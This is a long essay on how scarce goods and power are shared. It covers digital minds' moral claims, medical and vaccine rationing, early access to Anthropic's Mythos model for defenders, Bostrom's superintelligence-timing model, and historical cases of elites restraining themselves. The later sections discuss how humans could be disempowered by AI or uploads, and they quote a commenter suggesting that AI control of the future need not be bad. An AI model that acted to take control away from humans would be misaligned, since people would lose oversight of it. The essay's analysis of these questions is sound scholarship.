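Another reason a digital mind might have a stronger moral claim is speed, since a fast one could fit many years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect hardware costs to rise roughly in proportion to speed at first, so running faster wouldn't make each year of experience much cheaper. But a rich digital mind could keep buying more years of experience, while a rich human soon runs out of ways to do so.

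Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. Evolution limits human enjoyment through boredom and satiety, and it probably made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. An engineer could in principle design a mind without these limits.

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, creating minds that are easy to please might be enough to produce high well-being. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Many philosophers would say that satisfying such an odd desire doesn't make a life go well, but a digital mind could also want friendship and knowledge and get them in virtual reality with few resources.

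How much well-being a given amount of resources can produce also depends on the size of the minds. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, huge numbers of tiny minds would produce the most. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would produce more. It would be quite a coincidence if the most efficient size were close to that of a human mind.

### Efficiency and numbers

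Shulman and Bostrom's list also includes the ability to reproduce quickly. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, objects that including it confuses numbers with efficiency. A trillion digital minds might have more total well-being than all humans, but that wouldn't show that any of them used resources more efficiently.

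The two advantages can have opposite effects. Suppose one human shares 100 units of resources with digital minds. Each unit produces one unit of well-being for the human or ten for a digital mind. The table shows how many of the 100 units the human gets under four rules. The third rule gives extra weight to those who are badly off by adding up the square roots of everyone's well-being, so that going from 1 to 4 counts as much as going from 4 to 9.

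| Rule | Human's share with 1 digital mind | Human's share with 1,000 digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total well-being | 0 | 0 |
| Equal resources | 50 | 0.1 |
| Extra weight to the worse off | 9.1 | 0.01 |
| Equal well-being | 90.9 | 1.0 |

The digital mind's efficiency leaves the human with nothing under the first rule. Under the last rule it increases the human's share, because the digital mind needs only a tenth as much to be equally well off. Larger numbers of digital minds shrink the human's share under every rule that gives the human anything. A society that wanted to protect humans while treating everyone equally would therefore have more to fear from rapid copying than from efficient minds.

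The evidence for greater efficiency is also thin. The Arb Research post points out that Shulman and Bostrom give little support for the claim that digital minds would be cheaper to keep alive. The first uploads would be extremely inefficient at the running costs given in the LessWrong analysis of emulation. Digital minds built from scratch might need much less hardware, but nobody knows how much a conscious one would need.

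The post also questions whether a mind that never got bored could function, since it might repeat one pleasure forever. That life could still be excellent if pleasure is all that matters, but poor if a good life needs a balance of different things.

A deeper problem is how to compare pleasure in two different minds. The post suggests that the most intense pleasure might be equally intense for every conscious being, in which case no engineer could build a mind with a higher peak. A commenter replied that one could gradually change a digital copy of a human brain, making its experiences slightly more intense at each step. This might show that the final mind felt more than the original, but it might not show how much more, which the table's factor of ten requires.

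### What different moral views imply

Some utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom write that on this view, if super-beneficiaries existed and everyone complied, people ought to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish" once humans were no longer useful. They don't recommend this, and look for a compromise that would leave humans a small share.

Rights-based views are more protective. Many of them hold that giving one's own property to whoever would benefit most is generous but not required, and that taking other people's property for this purpose is wrong. But these rights protect only people who own enough to live on. People who had lost their jobs to digital minds might depend on public payments, and the digital minds could have an equal claim to those payments.

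Suppose a country pays each of its 100 million people a basic income of $20,000 a year, which costs $2 trillion. If 900 million digital minds joined and the budget stayed the same, equal payments would fall to $2,000 each. Shulman and Bostrom worry that such payments would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive.

The Arb Research post replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay extra benefits to disabled people, and hardly anyone thinks this discriminates against everyone else. If a human needed $10,000 a year to live and a digital mind needed $100, the country could support all of them for $1.09 trillion. But even this would exceed the budget after the digital population doubled only four times, unless digital minds paid enough tax to cover their own costs.

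Limits on copying could address that, though they would restrict a freedom that most societies give human parents. Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably set quotas or require parents to show in advance that they could support their children. If such rules would be fair to humans, applying them to digital minds need not be discriminatory. The same reasoning would support Dearnaley's rule that all copies of a person share one vote.

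Some philosophers base justice on terms that everyone could accept in a bargain. On this view, humans could claim a large share while they were powerful, but their claim would shrink as they lost bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes very close to "might makes right".

Humans might also claim a right to favour their own kind, just as countries now pay more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing many human groups. The argument might not even exclude digital minds, because a person could have closer ties to a digital colleague or assistant than to a stranger on another continent.

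Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functioning and conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. This would apply most clearly to a faithful upload of a person, if the upload were conscious. The Arb Research post notes that someone who believes only biological brains can be conscious could accept this principle and still deny that any digital mind has interests. The principle therefore can't settle whether the first digital minds have any moral claims.

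Moral views also differ on whether anyone should create super-beneficiaries. If good new lives make the world better, failing to create them could forfeit most of the future's potential value. If morality requires helping people but not creating happy new ones, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and there may be a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this second view would give people no reason to protect future generations from climate change. The Arb Research post answers that someone can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting the strict version.

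Once super-beneficiaries exist, their interests count along with those of other existing people, so this argument against their claims no longer works. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to create them therefore has to stop the first one from being created, probably without knowing whether it would be conscious.

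## How scarce protection has been rationed

People who agree that everyone matters equally must still decide who gets the last dose. Unlike most disputes about who goes first, disputes over scarce medical treatment have a long record. In the 1940s an expert committee gave penicillin, then a new drug, to American soldiers before civilians, without consulting the public. In the 1960s committees in Seattle chose which kidney patients could use the few dialysis machines, and favoured parents and churchgoers.

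### Four families of rules

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts proposed allocation rules into four families. One family treats people equally, for example through a lottery or a queue. A lottery gives everyone the same chance and is hard to corrupt, but it may pick somebody who would gain four months of life over somebody who would gain 40 years. A queue favours people who hear the news early, can travel quickly and don't have to be at work, even though it seems as neutral as a lottery.

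Other rules favour the worst off, either the people most likely to die without treatment or the youngest, who have had the least life so far. Rules that maximise total benefit count either lives saved or years of life saved. The remaining rules concern usefulness, and either give priority to people who will help others, such as workers who make vaccines, or reward people who already have, such as organ donors. Volunteers who tested the first brain implants might have a similar claim to a better model. Persad and colleagues don't consider ability to pay a plausible rule for scarce life-saving treatment, though it may well decide who gets an enhancement first.

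Suppose a deadly new disease threatens a city of 10,000 people, and a programme can give a protective drug to only 1,000 of them. People who take the drug can't die from the disease, but they can still infect others.

| Group | People | Chance of dying without the drug | Years left if they survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 2,000 | 10% | 10 |
| Young adults | 7,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Hospital staff | 1,000 | 3% | 35 |

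The next table shows who would get the places under each rule, counting only the benefit to the people who take the drug.

| Rule | Who gets the 1,000 places | Lives saved | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, by lottery | 200 old people, 700 young adults, 100 staff | 37 | 1,145 |
| Worst off, meaning most likely to die | Old people | 100 | 1,000 |
| Worst off, meaning least life so far | Young adults | 20 | 1,200 |
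| Greatest benefit, in lives | Old people | 100 | 1,000 |
| Greatest benefit, in years of life | Young adults | 20 | 1,200 |
| Usefulness | Hospital staff | 30 | 1,050 |

Choosing a family of rules doesn't settle who gets the drug, because helping the worst off and maximising benefit can each favour either the old or the young. The table makes priority for hospital staff look wasteful because it leaves out their patients. If protecting staff kept enough of them at work to save more than 70 other people, giving them priority would save more lives than any other rule. Persad and colleagues also justify such priority on the grounds that protecting useful people can protect others, not that useful people matter more in themselves.

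Persad and colleagues reject queues because wealth and connections then determine who gets treated. They also reject treating the sickest first, because that ignores how much the treatment will help. If old people were the sickest but the drug prevented only a tenth of their deaths, they would still get every place under this rule, and it would save 10 lives instead of 100.

Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines a lottery with priority for youth, good prognosis and saving the most lives. Usefulness also counts in a public health emergency. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, ahead of both infants and the old, partly because they have already had years of care and education and need more time to carry out their plans. But Persad and colleagues call the system a framework and give no formula for balancing its parts. In the invented city, choosing young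 adults over old people saves 200 more years of life but 80 fewer lives, and the framework does not settle whether that is the better choice. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute many of the system's conclusions.

### COVID-19 vaccines

*Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that in 2020 Emanuel and other ethicists proposed much the same four values for rationing during the pandemic. When vaccines arrived that December, most countries vaccinated health workers and older people first, which combined usefulness with saving lives. Allocation between countries depended much more on wealth.

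COVAX, an international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to vaccinate 20 percent of the people in the poorer countries it supported by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization set a target of 40 percent for every country. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports how many people had had a full course by 8 December 2021, a year after the first vaccination outside a trial. The share was 68.8 percent in high-income countries, 50.1 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 29.8 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 3.6 percent in low-income countries. The paper explains that some countries had obtained a larger share of the supply, and that manufacturers failed to deliver all the doses they had contracted to supply to COVAX. Other doses arrived unpredictably and close to their expiry dates, and some people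 hesitated to get vaccinated.

Watson and colleagues fitted a model of COVID-19's spread to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimate that vaccination averted 19.8 million deaths in its first year (95 percent credible interval 19.1 to 20.4 million). Only about 180,000 of these were in low-income countries. Meeting the COVAX vaccination target there would have averted about 81,000 more deaths (45 percent of that number), and meeting the WHO target would have averted about 200,000 more (111 percent).

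The intervals around those two percentages are narrow (42 to 49 and 105 to 118), but they understate the uncertainty. The estimates rely on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and for many countries researchers had to estimate those with another model. When Watson and colleagues used officially reported COVID-19 deaths instead, their estimate of how many deaths vaccines prevented in low-income countries fell from 180,000 to about 20,000.

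These scenarios give poor countries more doses without taking any from rich ones. In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) instead modelled redistributing the existing supply among 152 countries. They estimated that sharing vaccines fully from the start, in proportion to adult population, would have reduced deaths by about 1.3 million by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39 percent in low-income countries but risen by 22 percent in high-income ones. If each rich country had shared only after offering vaccines to everyone over 40, the reduction would have been much smaller. Few countries reached that point before the middle of 2021, and many poor countries had large outbreaks before then.

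The result depends heavily on how people would have behaved. In the model, about 133 people per 100,000 died without extra sharing. Full sharing alone reduced deaths to about 115 per 100,000, or to 84 if countries that gave up vaccines also relaxed their restrictions more slowly. Moore and colleagues call the size of any such change in behaviour highly speculative.

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 poorer countries in the first months of vaccination to separate the effect of getting more doses from that of getting them sooner. If those countries had vaccinated people as fast as selected rich countries did, they could have avoided 54 to 94 percent of their COVID-19 deaths, depending on the country. If they had received the same number of doses as they actually did, but as early as the rich countries, they would have avoided 6 to 50 percent. Late access can therefore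 lead to many deaths even if latecomers eventually get just as much.

### An AI model for defenders first

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful developers, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

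Anthropic named eleven partners among the first users, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

Anthropic gave priority to organisations that were useful for protecting as many people as possible. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group underrepresented power, water and healthcare. A rule that favoured the worst off might have started with small hospitals and water companies that can't afford security staff.

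Most European cybersecurity agencies had little contact with Anthropic at first, though Britain was already running its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the project. In September, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA had access to a newer version of Mythos.

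An organisation outside the US, such as an electricity company, could meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still lose access if the US government intervened. In mid-June the government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic restored global access about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026).

Outside reviewers agreed that Mythos Preview was a real advance, but they were less sure how much it helped defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in three of ten attempts. But the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

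Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on these tests, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. Organisations found many more flaws after the project began, but they were also spending much more to find them. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

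If Epoch AI is right, organisations left out of the project could already have found many of their flaws with commercially available models, so keeping the model away from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to the partners.

### Protection that spills over

A private shelter protects only the people inside, but a vaccine can also protect people who never receive it, by making its recipients less likely to infect them. Watson and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the deaths vaccines averted were among people the vaccine protected directly. They attribute the rest of the averted deaths, about 4.3 million, to less infection and less crowded hospitals.

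Repairing software can protect many people outside the organisation that does the repair, since a fix in a popular web browser reaches everyone who installs the update. But some of Glasswing's benefits stayed with its partners. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which did little for customers of other banks.

Even a repair that would help everyone needs someone to make it. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately reported 530 to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The maintainers had repaired only 75 of these, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many more repairs were probably coming, since Anthropic normally allows 90 days before it makes a flaw public. But finding a flaw protects no one until it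 is repaired, so the maintainers may have needed extra staff more than the partners needed early access.

Spillover can reverse the ranking of the groups in the invented city. If the programme offered a vaccine that also prevented infection, giving all 1,000 places to young adults would save more lives than giving them to the old if it prevented more than 80 deaths among other people and vaccinating the old prevented none. If the programme instead offered places in a sealed shelter, the hospital staff couldn't treat anybody, so giving them priority would save only their own 30 lives, while the same places could save 100 old people.

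The case for protecting useful people first depends on whether they can still be useful once protected. A minister running the emergency response from a shelter might save many lives, but most powerful people have no such role. Persad and colleagues question whether a country in a flu pandemic needs to save all its legislators.

Private protection may also weaken a powerful group's reasons to protect everyone else. People who rely on their neighbours' vaccinations or on shared software have a selfish reason to help pay for them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* that such self-interest could lead countries to share vaccines. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculates that every dollar rich economies spent on vaccinating poorer ones averted $28 of economic losses in the rich economies.

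Self-interest is a less reliable reason for rich countries to share vaccines than that figure suggests. In Moore and colleagues' model, full sharing increased deaths in rich countries if they relaxed their restrictions as quickly as they really did. A government that cared only about its own citizens might therefore gain financially from sharing vaccines but see more of those citizens die.

### Why the old may want to go faster

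People also disagree about how soon a technology that could extend life should arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

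Age makes little difference to that choice. The limit would be about 99 percent for someone with 10 years left to live and 96 percent for someone with 60 years left. The main conflict is over how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer, because many old people would die in the meantime.

In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, m is a person's yearly risk of death, which is one divided by the number of years they can expect to live. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p, and safety work reduces this danger at a rate r. The wait that gives the person the most expected years of life is

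(1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − 1/1,400)],

or no wait at all if the result is negative. Bostrom uses the 40-year average. The table also applies his formula to people with 10 and 60 years left, and assumes that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, which makes r about 0.105.

| Years the person has left | Best wait if a launch today has a 20% risk | Best wait if a launch today has a 50% risk |
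|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 12.7 years |

Waiting 12.7 years would reduce a 50 percent risk to about 13 percent. But somebody with a life expectancy of 10 years would have only a 28 percent chance of living until the launch.

The model probably understates this conflict, because it keeps each person's yearly risk of death constant until the launch. Under this assumption, someone expected to live another 60 years has a 15 percent chance of dying during a ten-year wait. The actual risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is about 0.07 percent a year, or less than 1 percent over ten years. Many young people could therefore reasonably wait longer than the table suggests.

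Bostrom expects people who are ill, poor or miserable to prefer an earlier launch too, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore usually favour speed. Someone who thought 70 years made a full life would disagree, because an early disaster would deprive the young of years the old had already had. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful superintelligence might cure.

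Persad and colleagues defend priority for the young by pointing out that everyone who is 65 now was once 25. This is a good defence of a lasting rule, under which everyone gets a turn at being young, but it doesn't work for a single launch date, because someone who is 80 at launch was never young when the treatment existed.

The old could accept the danger of an ordinary life-extending drug and take it first while the young waited for the results, but they couldn't take the risk of superintelligence alone, because the young would share the danger.

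Bostrom's critics doubt that people would, or should, choose a date for superintelligence by counting their own expected years of life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for children favours a later date, but replied that people also care about their parents, which favours an earlier one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58 he is well above the world's median age, but he fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

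Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because nobody fully controls the date and a badly run pause could backfire. The models also leave out future generations, who could lose far more than anyone alive now. He tentatively advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing briefly before using it widely so that researchers could test the finished system.

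The length of that pause might depend on who was in charge. Bostrom worries that if the decision-makers were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might prefer to wait, and the launch might never come. He thinks competition would probably prevent this. An elderly leader would have an incentive to launch sooner, and could impose on billions of younger people a risk that few of them would choose.

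## When have rules restrained the stronger side?

A rationing rule helps people without power only if the people with power follow it. Stronger groups have often accepted limits on how they treated weaker ones, and scholars disagree about why. The stronger group may have feared the damage the weaker group could do, benefited from restraint, or had enough members who thought restraint was right. The reason matters for uploads and AI, because a large enough gap in ability could leave humans unable to do much damage or offer much in return for restraint.

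### Voting rights and the fear of revolution

Before 1832 at most 3 percent of the English population could vote, but by 1928 nearly all British adults could. This is puzzling because the people who controlled the state gave power to people likely to tax them.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. They could have paid the poor to stay calm, but the poor knew the payments would stop once the danger had passed. Extending the vote helped solve this commitment problem because poor voters could then set taxes themselves, even when there was no threat of revolution.

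In their model the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, each with probability q. Let y be a poor person's yearly income, T the most the elite could add to it through taxes, and R what a poor person would get each year after a revolution. The poor value next year's income at β times this year's. In a dangerous year, a policy of paying them only when they are dangerous is worth as much to them as a steady income of

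y + T(1 − β + βq).

If this is less than R, payments cannot prevent a revolution. Democracy gives them y + T every year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that y is 10, T is 6, R is 13 and β is 0.9. If danger comes one year in five, the payments are worth 11.7, which is less than 13, so the poor would rather revolt and the elite has to give them the vote. If danger comes every second year, the payments are worth 13.3 and the elite can keep its power by paying. It can do this whenever q is above about 0.44. The vote is therefore most useful to a group that is rarely dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before full democracy.

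The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. Voting rights were a better guarantee than a payment, but the elite could still revoke them.

The main historical evidence is that reforms came during or after unrest. Prime Minister Earl Grey introduced Britain's first reform bill in 1831 after years of riots, and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, and Germany and Sweden became full democracies during the unrest at the end of the First World War. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that new ideals were the main cause, because Enlightenment writings had circulated across Europe for decades before most of these reforms. Redistribution followed the reforms. British taxes rose from 8 percent of national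 product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

Four countries are a small sample, and industrialisation and war were changing much else at the same time. Acemoglu and Robinson also accept that British women won the vote mostly because attitudes changed. Some suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they never seriously threatened a revolution.

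### Rioters who did not get the vote

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested the theory more directly. Farm labourers across the English countryside took part in the Swing riots between August 1830 and the spring of 1831. The general election of 1831 soon followed and was in effect a referendum on reform, which the House of Commons had just approved by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies.

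Each extra riot nearby raised reformers' share of a constituency's seats by 0.47 percentage points (roughly 0.1 to 0.8, given the standard error), after adjusting for earlier support and local conditions. Across England, reformers' share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. By this estimate, riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. Aidt and Franck describe the riots' contribution as about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is closer to two-fifths.

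Riots might have been more common in places that were already turning towards reform. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used a constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent to help predict how many riots it had, because the riots spread along the roads from there. This method and another that compared similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large. These results, and the fact that the riots did not predict how the same places had voted in 1830, before most of the rioting, are good evidence that fear changed votes.

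The evidence that fear changed the minds of people already in Parliament is weaker. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), a later study of the 302–301 vote, found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important role. Violence in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but violence in the countryside did not.

The labourers who rioted gained little. The 1832 act gave the vote to better-off householders and tenants but not to the labourers, and the Whig government that passed it had put down their riots by force. When people in power feel threatened, they may therefore make concessions to a third group that seems safer to share power with. If humans threatened the owners of advanced AI, the owners might share control with a few governments or large investors.

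### Groups that were already rising

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, think fear of the poor is overrated as a cause of democratisation. In their account, merchants and industrialists who were growing rich under an autocracy wanted protection from a state that could seize their wealth, and they had the money to fight for it. The masses play no active part in the basic version of their model.

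The two theories make different predictions about inequality. Ansell and Samuels expect unequal incomes to favour democracy, because a growing industrial class raises inequality as it pulls away from the poor, but they expect unequal landholding to hinder it, because landowners have more to lose. Britain's Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when incomes are equal to 1 when one person has all the income, was 0.51 in the reform year of 1867. China's was 0.24 in 1880, when nearly everyone was poor.

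Their main data cover 55 countries and go back to the nineteenth century. A rise in income inequality from one of the lowest levels to one of the highest made an autocracy four to six times as likely to democratise in a given year. A similar rise in rural inequality made it eight to twelve times less likely. The effects kept the predicted direction but lost statistical significance in the strictest version of this test, which controlled for fixed differences between countries and between years. Inequality also helped mostly to predict moves to partial democracy.

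Both accounts could be right about different reforms, since the 1832 act brought in the middle class and later ones brought in workers. But if Ansell and Samuels are right about the early reforms, the groups that won legal protection were getting stronger, so their theory gives people who are getting weaker little reason to expect the same. If there were uploads or independent AI systems, they would be the rising groups, and the rules they demanded would protect them from human governments.

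### Treaties that failed when power shifted

Native American nations had treaties, and sometimes court rulings, in their favour. The Cherokee had taken up settled farming, as Thomas Jefferson's government had urged, and had treaties recognising their land. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce it. In 1835 a small faction signed a treaty giving up the land without the Cherokee government's authority. Soldiers began forcing out about 16,000 people in 1838, and around 4,000 died.

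The Lakota Sioux fought the US Army until it agreed to abandon its forts along the Bozeman Trail. The treaty of 1868 reserved the Black Hills for them, and none of the land could be taken without the signatures of three-quarters of their adult men. But the balance of power changed, and the treaty held for less than a decade. Prospectors found gold in the hills in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took them with the signatures of about a tenth of the men. More than a century later, in 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

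In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that removing the Cherokee was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other nations less reason to trust American offers and so made later wars more damaging to the United States. If so, the harm came too late and was spread across too many people to deter the settlers who wanted the land.

Assadi's example of nearly total dispossession is Tasmania, where British colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population in the 1820s and early 1830s and removed most of the survivors to an island. The colonial agent George Augustus Robinson negotiated with the survivors, and the historian Henry Reynolds argues that they agreed to leave because Robinson had promised they could return. This casts doubt on Assadi's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, and Tasmania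 may be another case of a broken promise. Assadi is right that conquest did not always go so far, since some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule.

### When the old elite writes the new rules

A weaker group can also win a formal reform that changes little. After the 1832 Reform Act, 123 British constituencies still had fewer than 1,000 voters, and landlords could see how their tenants voted until Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872. Prussia let ordinary men vote but sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and made them declare their choices aloud.

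Acemoglu and Robinson later developed a theory of why this happens. An elite that loses formal power has more reason to spend money on informal power, through lobbying, bribery or private violence. In the American South, most planters lost their slaves after the Civil War but kept their land. By the early twentieth century, white elites had used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from most Black men, although the Constitution still guaranteed it.

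Outgoing rulers can protect themselves by writing the next constitution. The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found that about two-thirds of the countries that became democracies after the Second World War did so under a constitution inherited from the old regime. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote Chile's 1980 constitution, which reserved Senate seats for appointees and made it hard for presidents to remove military commanders. Those provisions lasted until 2005. In *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy*, Ansell and Samuels (2018) similarly argue that economic elites can be comfortable with democracy because they help to design it.

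This hurts the people a reform was meant to help, but it may help humans if AI systems or uploads eventually become the stronger side. As the outgoing elite, humans could write the first rules. Chile is an imperfect precedent because its generals still commanded the army after they gave up the presidency. Their constitution protected them for 15 years partly because they could still have staged another coup.

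### Protecting people who could not fight back

Britain's campaign against slavery is the best-known case of a strong state paying to protect people who had little power over it. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, then used its navy and diplomats to suppress the trade elsewhere. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of national income a year for 60 years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. It paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Most of them had to keep working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838.

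Enslaved people did have some power. Tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which helped persuade Parliament that slavery was dangerous to maintain. But British troops crushed that revolt, and fear of revolts in British colonies cannot explain why the navy spent decades chasing Brazilian and Spanish slave ships. Principle must be a large part of the explanation.

The slave owners mostly resisted abolition. Parliament restrained them because it was stronger and enough of its members answered to anti-slavery voters. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to religious campaigners whose votes both parties needed. Principle therefore prevailed because the powerful were divided, but only after British ships had carried about three million Africans across the Atlantic.

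Rules have also protected children, who have even less power than enslaved adults had. In 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the rule. Severely disabled people have gained protection too. US public schools had shut out more than a million disabled children before a 1975 law required schools to educate them.

These laws show that people can have secure rights without being able to threaten anybody. But children and disabled people had parents who could vote, sue and campaign. Every legislator had also been a child and could become disabled, so the strong were protecting their families and themselves. An upload would remember being human and might have human relatives, which would give it some of the same reasons to protect humans. An AI would have no such memories or relatives and would not risk becoming human, so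 it would lack those reasons.

Even these ties have failed to protect people. Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941, and many more by other means. Most of the victims had families, but they could not turn to an independent court or a free press.

### Can owners stay powerful without working?

Hanson hopes that humans can live on their investments once uploads do the work. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares people in that position to Europe's landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways. Within a century or two, industrialists had overtaken them, often without anyone confiscating the aristocrats' property.

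Millidge gives several reasons. The new wealth came from new kinds of capital, which landowners did not understand well. They could not buy a share of everything, because founders often started with a small loan, reinvested profits and never needed outside investors. Shareholders also know much less about a company than its managers do, and this gap would be wider if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than their investors.

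His main argument is that newcomers' gains compound. If newcomers keep even 1 percent of the wealth created in each round of growth, they can invest it in the next round, and the original owners' share keeps falling. Suppose the original owners begin with everything and then receive their proportional share of all growth, except for a fraction l of that share, which goes to newcomers. Once the economy has grown by a factor of G, the original owners' share is G^(−l) and their wealth has grown by a factor of G^(1−l).

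| Leak to newcomers | Original owners' share after 10-fold growth | Their share after 1,000-fold growth | Growth in their wealth after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 933 times |
| 10% | 79% | 50% | 501 times |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 32 times |

If existing owners fail to capture only a small part of new value, the problem is less serious than Millidge suggests, at least until growth becomes enormous. But he thinks incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value. At that rate, the original owners would soon hold only a tiny share of total wealth, though they would still be 32 times as rich as before. Millidge accepts that people could live far better than they do now while losing control of the economy. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one commenter argued that such a peaceful decline need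 not be bad if AI systems deserve control of the future as much as human children do.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect almost the opposite. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because factories needed workers, so building more of them raised wages and lowered returns. If robots could do all the work, this would no longer happen. Nearly everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, provided they saved most of their income and invested it well.

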